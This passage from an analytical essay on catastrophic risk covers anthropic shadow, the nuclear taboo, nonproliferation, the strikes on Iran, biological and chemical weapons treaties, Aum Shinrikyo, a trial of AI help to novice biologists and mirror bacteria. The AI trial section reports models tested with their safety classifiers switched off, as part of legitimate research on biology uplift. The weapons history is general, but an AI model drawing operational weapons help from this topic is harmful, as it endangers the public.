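People can only study a past that humanity survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. They called the hidden part of the danger an anthropic shadow.

Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and Q the chance that the catastrophe would leave no observers. The share of possible histories with surviving observers that include a catastrophe is P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ). If P is 10 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, that share is about 1.1 per cent. Survivors who estimated the danger by counting past catastrophes would tend to underestimate it by a factor of about nine. If Q were 100 per cent, survivors would never find such a catastrophe in their past, however likely it had been.

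For most nuclear wars, Q is probably far below 100 per cent. A war in 1962 or 1983 could have killed hundreds of millions of people and still left many survivors. If P and Q are both 10 per cent, survivors would see a rate of about 9.1 per cent, close to the true one. One might also count people instead of histories, since a war that halved the population would leave half as many people to look back on it. This is equivalent to setting Q at 50 per cent, which would make a true risk of 10 per cent look like 5.3 per cent. So observation selection might justify doubling an estimate based on the quiet years, but not multiplying it by a hundred.

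Critics doubt that the correction is justified at all. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias estimates the way survivorship bias does. An investor who studies only the companies that still exist leaves out failed companies he could have included. Someone who observes that humanity has survived hasn't left anything out, and survival was more likely if the risk was low.

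In an older thought experiment by John Leslie, another philosopher, a prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and all of them miss. Although he could not have observed his own death, his survival still needs an explanation, and he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, people who have lived through 81 years without nuclear war have some reason to think that the danger was never very high.

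Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence. If it does, survival suggests that the risk was low. If one should instead take one's existence for granted, the absence of a catastrophe that would have killed everyone provides no information about its risk. The disagreement matters much less for nuclear war than for an asteroid that would end all human life. It also has little bearing on near-misses, since people survive them and can count them.

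In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) makes a related complaint that scholars' work has a "survivability bias", and urges them to acknowledge that a catastrophe is possible. The complaint is about what scholars are willing to imagine, and it stands whichever side is right about the statistics.

### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why nuclear states have spared enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Bennett finds that leaders have considered nuclear use most seriously when fighting a costly conventional war against an opponent that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea, although General Douglas MacArthur repeatedly asked for authority to do so and President Eisenhower considered it in 1953. Nor did it use them in Vietnam, although General William Westmoreland had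 a secret study made of using them at Khe Sanh.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gave the best-known explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argued that after 1945 Americans came to regard these weapons as unlike any others and their use as morally unacceptable, so leaders could no longer weigh them simply as larger bombs. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented this. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that the administration had to find some way to remove the taboo, which implies that he felt constrained by it.

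These cases have other explanations. North Korea and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, so American leaders could not rule out retaliation. Nuclear weapons were also of doubtful use against troops scattered in mountains and jungle, and if they had failed, Moscow would have feared them less. The Falklands War is a better test, because Argentina had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally who would use them on its behalf. But Bennett knows of no credible public evidence that Britain considered a nuclear attack, and Britain won without one, so it may never have been tempted.

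Survey experiments can separate moral refusal from calculation, at least among the public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the site. They varied how likely each strike was to succeed. If people felt a true taboo, most should have refused the nuclear strike even when it was much more likely to succeed.

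Only about a fifth of survey respondents preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Most people's reluctance therefore seems to have come from judging that nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would set a bad precedent.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to imagine a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. More than half preferred the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and just under half still did when it would kill two million.

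These results damage the idea of a strong taboo among ordinary Americans more than they damage Tannenwald's account of leaders. The respondents were answering a questionnaire and would not have to live with the consequences. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery revised the Iran experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that support for the attack fell when people were prompted to think about law and ethics. A president has lawyers, allies and generals to raise those concerns. But voters might forgive him for ordering an attack, and if the surveys are right, he should not expect public horror to stop him.

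If leaders have mostly been calculating, non-nuclear countries have been safe partly because nuclear weapons offered little that conventional bombs did not. That would be rational restraint, but a smaller and more precise warhead, or a losing war, could undermine it. If leaders feel a real taboo, it protects countries that cannot retaliate, which deterrence does not. But a taboo on starting a nuclear war would help little in a false alarm, because a leader who believed a first strike was retaliation would think the other side had already broken the taboo. Baum and colleagues list this kind of mistaken first strike as a separate scenario.

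## Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, so only nine could break a taboo on using them. That small number keeps the total risk down. If 25 equally dangerous states had them, the total risk would be nearly three times as high, and there would be about eight times as many pairs of nuclear-armed states that might fight. In the early 1960s, well-informed people expected the number to end up much closer to 25.

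### The forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Carl Robichaud in Asterisk, he was relying on a secret study by McNamara, who listed eight states that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara added that many more could follow as costs fell.

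McNamara's list proved more accurate than Kennedy's number. Four of the eight countries on it (China, Israel, India and South Africa) built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, had the industry and scientists to build them but did not. McNamara failed to list Pakistan and North Korea, which also built nuclear weapons.

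The forecasters' main mistake was to assume that any country able to make the bomb would make it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet resisted the temptation, but many have resisted since. Six states built nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1967, and only four more have done so since, most recently North Korea. About two dozen others keep some of the technical means as a hedge.

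Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits of the bomb against its drawbacks and decided against it. That is rational restraint on a much larger scale than Waltz described, since he was mostly interested in how states behave once they are armed. But other governments had spent decades increasing the drawbacks and reducing the benefits. It is more useful to ask what would happen if those conditions changed than whether the states that declined chose freely, which partly depends on what "freely" means.

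### How the treaty works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. In return for access to civilian nuclear technology, every other member promises not to acquire the weapons and accepts inspections. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

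The treaty helps most where two rivals would both prefer to do without the bomb but each fears the other is building one. Inspections let each see that the other is holding back. Regional agreements do the same for whole continents. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined one that bans nuclear weapons there.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains why inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Producing these materials usually takes large plants that give off detectable emissions, while a small team could assemble the weapon itself in an ordinary laboratory. Each government declares its nuclear material and sites. Inspectors then visit, check the operating records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything. The agency treats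 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

This system works badly against a government that doesn't declare everything. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that they had almost entirely missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. But it applies only to states that accept it, and Robichaud counts 140 that have.

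A government can also get close to a bomb without breaking any rule, because the treaty allows members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Specialists call this hedging and distinguish it from hiding a weapons programme or openly racing to finish one. Allison and Herzog worry that AI and 3D printing will make programmes easier to hide more quickly than inspectors can improve their methods. They model this with two index numbers they chose themselves, so their result illustrates the worry and is not a forecast.

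Export controls are the main way to deny states the technology for a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only to buyers who accepted inspections, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still bought and sold enrichment technology through a private network for years.

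Any member may leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. No other member has to accept its reasons, so a state can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then withdraw. Without this clause, fewer governments would probably have signed. The notice period also gives other governments some warning that the state may be about to build nuclear weapons.

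### Guarantees and sanctions

The treaty does not protect a country that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour. The United States has offered many such countries extended deterrence, a promise to defend them with its nuclear weapons if necessary. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) lists West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that considered or started weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. None of them finished one. The Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies.

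American protection came with conditions, which Washington enforced unevenly. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea to abandon its weapons programme and dropped a plan to withdraw troops from there. But Washington quietly accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal to preserve an important partnership, as CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) recounts.

Allies had reason to doubt the American promise. In 1961, when France had already tested its own bomb, President Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether he would be ready to trade New York for Paris. In *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation*, Panda (2025) sees that question returning today. To convince its other allies, the United States gave them a part in nuclear planning and stationed troops on their territory, so that any large attack would involve Americans from the start. It also built forces and defences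 intended to limit the damage a nuclear enemy could do to it.

According to van Hooft, those damage-limiting forces make Russia and China less confident that they could retaliate after an American first strike, and both have built new missiles in response. So the guarantees reduce the number of nuclear states but make some existing ones more nervous. Critics who want to end reliance on nuclear deterrence also have to account for the allies who gave up the bomb because of that deterrence.

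Weaker promises are worth much less. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads left on its territory, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but not to defend them. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it may not have been able to use them to prevent an invasion, but other governments can still conclude that it made a bad bargain.

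Sanctions raise the economic cost of building a bomb but don't reduce the benefit. The UN has imposed them on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, with mixed results. These cases probably make sanctions look less effective than they are, because governments that fear losing trade usually don't start a weapons programme, so the UN mostly imposes sanctions on those that care least about losing it.

A simple model shows how guarantees and sanctions work together. Suppose a government with no protector would gain 100 units from having a bomb and lose 30 by building it. An ally's guarantee reduces the gain in proportion to how much the government trusts the guarantee. Inspections and sanctions add another 30 to the expected loss, because the government has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and losing 60.

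| Trust in the ally | Inspections and sanctions | Value of the bomb | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ally | No | 100 | 30 | Build |
| 80% | No | 20 | 30 | Hold back |
| 50% | No | 50 | 30 | Build |
| 50% | Yes | 50 | 60 | Hold back |
| 30% | Yes | 70 | 60 | Build |

The government is equally rational in every row, but inspections and sanctions lower the level of trust below which it builds nuclear weapons from 70 per cent to 40 per cent. An alliance can therefore go through a bad period without producing a new nuclear state.

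The model leaves out conviction. Robichaud thinks that a shared norm against getting the bomb may matter more than guarantees, controls or sanctions, and that most members of the treaty see little military or political use for nuclear weapons. He may be right about most members, but many of them have no nuclear-armed enemy and could not easily build a bomb, so their restraint is a weak test of the norm. The better test is how governments with both the means and a motive have behaved.

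### Sweden, South Africa and North Korea

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. It was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had its own uranium. In 1954 the head of its armed forces publicly argued for a Swedish bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The government postponed the decision for years. In the meantime it allowed research that was officially about protection against nuclear attack but also taught Swedish scientists a good deal about bomb design.

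The case for a bomb weakened during the delay. Officers realized that it would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. The United States offered cheap enriched uranium for civilian reactors on condition that Sweden used it peacefully, which made the domestic reactors best suited to producing plutonium less attractive. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Nobody had bombed Sweden or imposed sanctions on it, so its decision is about as close to a free choice as any on record. But many Swedish planners expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union, despite their country's neutrality, and Sweden might have chosen differently without that expectation.

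South Africa went further. Its white minority government secretly built six nuclear weapons while Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in nearby Angola. By 1989 the Cubans had agreed to leave and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk had the weapons taken apart before South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and he did not reveal the program to the public until 1993.

Foreign pressure did not stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons, and export restrictions and an arms embargo may even have added to its sense of isolation. Pressure had more effect once the military threat had gone, because the bomb then had little use and made it harder to end the country's isolation. Most of the sanctions were about apartheid, though, so they are poor evidence of how well sanctions aimed at a nuclear programme work. South Africa is one of the main examples of nuclear disarmament, but de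 Klerk's government may have disarmed partly to keep the bomb from the black majority government likely to succeed it, a motive few people would want to repeat.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In the early 1990s inspectors found that it had secretly extracted plutonium, and it gave notice that it would withdraw. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

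Verification worked fairly well, because inspectors caught the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, but enforcement failed. North Korea traded little with the outside world, and China was unwilling to let it collapse. North Korean artillery could also shell Seoul, which made an American strike very dangerous. A government in that position may rationally decide to build a bomb and accept the punishment. The sanctions that followed made North Korea poorer without persuading it to disarm.

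### Bombing nuclear programmes

When inspections and sanctions fail, a government may try to destroy another country's nuclear programme by force. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor supplied by France, before it began operating. Supporters of the raid argue that without it, Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed any attempt to use the reactor for weapons. After the raid, Iraq turned to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors missed.

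The strike on Osirak therefore delayed Iraq's program by an uncertain amount of time and made its next attempt harder to detect. Defeat in the 1991 war ended that attempt, and UN inspectors with unusually strong powers then dismantled what was left. Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria is a better example for supporters of force, because Syria is not known to have tried again.

Whether a strike helps depends on how long it delays a programme and how much it strengthens the target's resolve. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance each year of completing a bomb. A strike makes this impossible for two years, but then the country tries harder and the yearly chance rises to 10 per cent. For nearly four years after the strike, the country is less likely to have a bomb than if nobody had attacked. After ten years, the chance that it has one is 57 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without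 the strike. If the strike had not changed the country's resolve, the ten-year chance would have been 34 per cent. The attacker can extend the delay by striking again, but that means fighting repeated wars.

Iran is now the most important test. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations to inspectors, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. A second American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but negotiations on nuclear limits had not started by November.

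The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran could not quickly rebuild an industry of that size, and as of August 2026 it was not known to have a weapon. Supporters of force can fairly cite these results.

But the attacks also left inspectors without most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025 they were in Iranian facilities almost every day. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency's conclusion that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of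 declared material. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

The 440.9 kilograms matter more than the larger figure because Iran had enriched them to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. They contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's measure. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave the same number but added that this does not mean Iran has a bomb. He said in June 2026 that most people believed the material was still near Isfahan. The agency's report shows that it cannot check this, but that is not evidence that Iran has moved anything.

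Iran's government says it cannot discuss renewed inspections while the American president is publicly threatening further attacks. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and it was restricting inspectors long before 2025. Still, the argument has some merit, because a country that expects to be bombed has reason to hide the location of its uranium from everyone. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. More sanctions will help locate the uranium only if they lead Iran to let inspectors back in.

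Nobody outside Iran's leadership knows whether the attacks have changed its intentions. Alexandra Bell, the head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that they may have pushed Iran into deciding to build a bomb, which it had not decided to do before. Other governments can compare Iran, which had no bomb and was attacked twice, with North Korea, which has one and has not been attacked. Some will conclude that they should never start a weapons programme, and others that they should finish one before anyone notices. Force is most defensible as a backstop when it leads to inspections, as it did in Iraq after 1991, but in Iran it has so far led to less inspection.

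### Doubts about the system in 2026

The wars in Iran also disrupted the treaty's review conference, which members hold about every five years. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks but had not agreed on a document when the conference ended on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed any expression of concern about North Korea and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new arms treaty.

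The conference had failed for the third time in a row, which its president, Do Hung Viet, called "disastrous for this regime". *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, rejects the idea that the failure is catastrophic. SWP has the better argument about the treaty's legal force, because members' obligations and the inspections continue whether or not a conference agrees on a text. Viet's worry is about a slower danger, that members may stop believing the treaty serves them. The treaty depends on that belief because any member can leave.

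Trust in American guarantees has probably fallen further than trust in the treaty. Dalton (2026) points out that many of the states now most likely to seek nuclear weapons are under American protection, whereas governments used to worry mainly about "rogue" states. In the first months of 2026, the Trump administration threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and to withdraw from NATO. *Nukes all around?*, an August 2026 CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, says that the new US National Defense Strategy dropped any explicit mention of extended deterrence. The Cipher Brief's *The nuclear umbrella is bent not broken* agrees that the words are missing but notes that the strategy does not renounce the policy, and Van Hooft writes that it still offers nuclear protection to Europe. Even if the policy stands, allies now have to infer it from a document that doesn't mention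 it, which makes the guarantee less firm.

Some American allies are looking for alternatives to the US nuclear umbrella. Rasmus Jarlov, who chairs the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he very much doubted that Trump would risk American cities to protect European ones (quoted in Emarat Al Youm, 2026). In March the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced France's first increase in warheads since 1992 and offered other European countries "forward deterrence", which could include temporary deployments of French nuclear-armed aircraft. Nine countries have joined. But France has not promised to use nuclear weapons to defend them, so de Gaulle's question about America now applies to France too.

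Sweden's prime minister has discussed the wartime deployment of British and French nuclear forces on Swedish soil, nearly 60 years after his country gave up the option of building a bomb. In South Korea, public support for a national nuclear arsenal has reached a record high. In July the United States opened talks on allowing the country to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes, which would bring it closer to being able to build a bomb. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has been reluctant to rule out revising her country's long-standing non-nuclear principles.

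CNBC stresses that none of this is a decision to build a bomb. Van Hooft does not expect allies to rush to build one either, partly because they would struggle to do it undetected. He expects more of them to hedge, and to buy accurate conventional missiles that could later carry nuclear warheads. In terms of the model, trust has fallen, but inspections and the threat of sanctions still deter allies from building a bomb.

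For the two dozen or so states able to build nuclear weapons, restraint is therefore only as dependable as the arrangements that make it worthwhile. If those arrangements failed, their leaders could decide to build without becoming any less cautious. A new American president could restore some trust in US security guarantees or destroy what remains. Tayal, in *How Dependable Are US Security Guarantees For Japan, S. Korea?*, cites an estimate that Japan would need three to five years to build a working arsenal. A government that waited until its protector had plainly gone would be exposed while it built, so it has reason to start preparing while the guarantee still stands.

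## Biological weapons, chemical weapons, reactors and airliners

Governments that renounce nuclear weapons accept inspections, which help show that their neighbours are keeping the same promise. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ weapons, has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale from the day it took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has inspectors and a better record. Airlines and nuclear power plants can also cause disasters, but their engineers rely less on restraint. They assume people will make mistakes, and they build barriers to contain the results.

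### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to, announcing the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroying its stocks by 1972. Britain proposed a worldwide ban, and its draft prohibited research on the weapons and allowed on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to the US Congress. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

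At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents, and reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, an organization founded in 1973 that also made medicines and vaccines. According to *Biopreparat*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, about half of the organization's staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes.

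The Soviet Union's purpose for the weapons is still unclear. Leitenberg found no evidence of a long-range missile that could carry them, and the bombers meant to deliver them could not reach the United States apart from Alaska. The targets would have been in Europe and China. Soviet leaders' willingness to cheat is easier to explain. A weapons plant could pass for a vaccine plant, and no inspector had the right to look inside. A treaty member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

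The lack of inspections may also have misled the Soviet Union. American agencies had fed it false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) summarizes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who think these reports may have led Soviet officials to expand their production of anthrax. In his later statement, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not cause the decision to break the treaty, but it could still have enlarged one part of a programme that already existed. Inspections in both countries would have given Soviet leaders a way to discover that the reports were false.

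An accident in the spring of 1979 nearly exposed the programme. Workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it before the machines ran again. Spores drifted over the neighbourhood. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count of 96 cases and 66 deaths, along with witnesses' estimate of about 105 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. The total is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

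The Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident but could not send anyone to check. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, but says there have almost certainly been others. The Soviet Union never used these weapons in war, as a theory of rational restraint would predict, but that restraint did not protect the people living next to the plant from an accident.

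Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory fled to Britain and described it. American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 under American pressure, but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

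More than 14 years passed between the treaty taking effect and the defection. If a secret programme has a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, it will stay hidden for 14 years about half the time. If inspections raise the yearly chance to 20 per cent, that falls to about 4 per cent of the time. Inspections that usually miss a secret programme in any one year could therefore still make a long-running one not worth the risk, provided that exposure brings a real penalty.

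Inspectors might not do even that well, because the same equipment makes both vaccines and weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement that members had negotiated for six years, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. However, Western governments later paid to convert Biopreparat's plants to civilian work, and Leitenberg writes that their access assured them that the work there was legitimate. They had much closer contact with the plants than occasional inspections would allow, and the plants' managers had reason to welcome the money.

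### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. On 7 July 2023 a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the declared American stockpile. OPCW (2023) confirmed that every declared stockpile had now been destroyed. According to a statement quoted by Voice of America, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, according to *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023).

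Inspectors can only oversee the destruction of chemical weapons that a government declares. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a rebel-held town in 2017. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting for its survival. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* (2023) quotes President Joe Biden accusing both Syria and Russia of still hiding programmes. Inspectors could get fuller access to Syria's sites only after rebels overthrew its government in December 2024.

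The treaty removed most of Syria's arsenal, which might otherwise have killed many more people or fallen to the armed groups that overran much of the country. But inspectors could do little about chlorine, which every member may keep because it has many ordinary uses. And after investigators had established who was responsible for chemical attacks, Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. Detection worked better than enforcement, as it had with North Korea's plutonium.

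Inspections explain only part of the difference between the two treaties. Chemical weapons are of limited use against an army with masks and protective suits, so most governments lost little by giving them up. The United States had renounced biological weapons without any inspections, and so far as anyone knows, most BWC members have kept their promise. Inspections make the most difference when a government wants the weapon and is deciding whether it could get away with having it.

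### Aum Shinrikyo

Both treaties bind states, and neither restrained Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader prophesied an apocalyptic war. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The fullest study of the cult's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton et al., 2011), led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. His team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The cult tried both biological and chemical weapons, but its biological programme failed. In 1993, for example, members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

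According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig thinks the cult did better with chemicals because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Such skill is often called tacit knowledge, because people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. Even the sarin attack was much less deadly than it could have been, partly because the cult made its sarin in a hurry and spread it crudely.

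The threat of punishment did not deter the cult, although Japan could execute its leaders and eventually did. By most accounts, they attacked the subway to disrupt a police raid they expected, so the threat of arrest affected the timing of the attack but did not prevent it. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated setbacks did not dissuade the cult from seeking biological weapons.

Aum is a real example of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and a lack of skill limited the harm it did. But Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state actor to make and spread this kind of biological weapon, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them, although he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he had acquired the skill Aum lacked through his work, where he had official permission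 to handle the bacteria. Two cases are too few to show how reliably a lack of skill prevents such attacks, and teaching or better tools could make the skill easier to acquire.

### Novices with AI models

One such tool is the large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which can explain laboratory work to beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes beginners more successful in a real laboratory. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off.

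The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the methods. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

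Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. On one core task, growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. A gap at least that large would arise about 6 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and more of its members than of the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

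Some participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The models also made mistakes that a beginner could not easily spot. These findings fit Danzig's view that some skills are easier to learn by watching and practising than by reading instructions.

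The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the main measure, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

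The study is also weak evidence about later systems, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and AI companies have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants had four hours of general training, while a determined group could work for years instead of weeks, hire specialists and practise with the models. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a lone beginner at home would succeed less often.

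Most of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Five participants in the group completed all three core tasks. The lack of skill that held Aum back may therefore be a weaker barrier than Danzig's remark suggests, at least for people with a good laboratory and internet connection.

### Mirror life

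Restraint is easier to organize before anyone has the technology. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* by 38 scientists, warned against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

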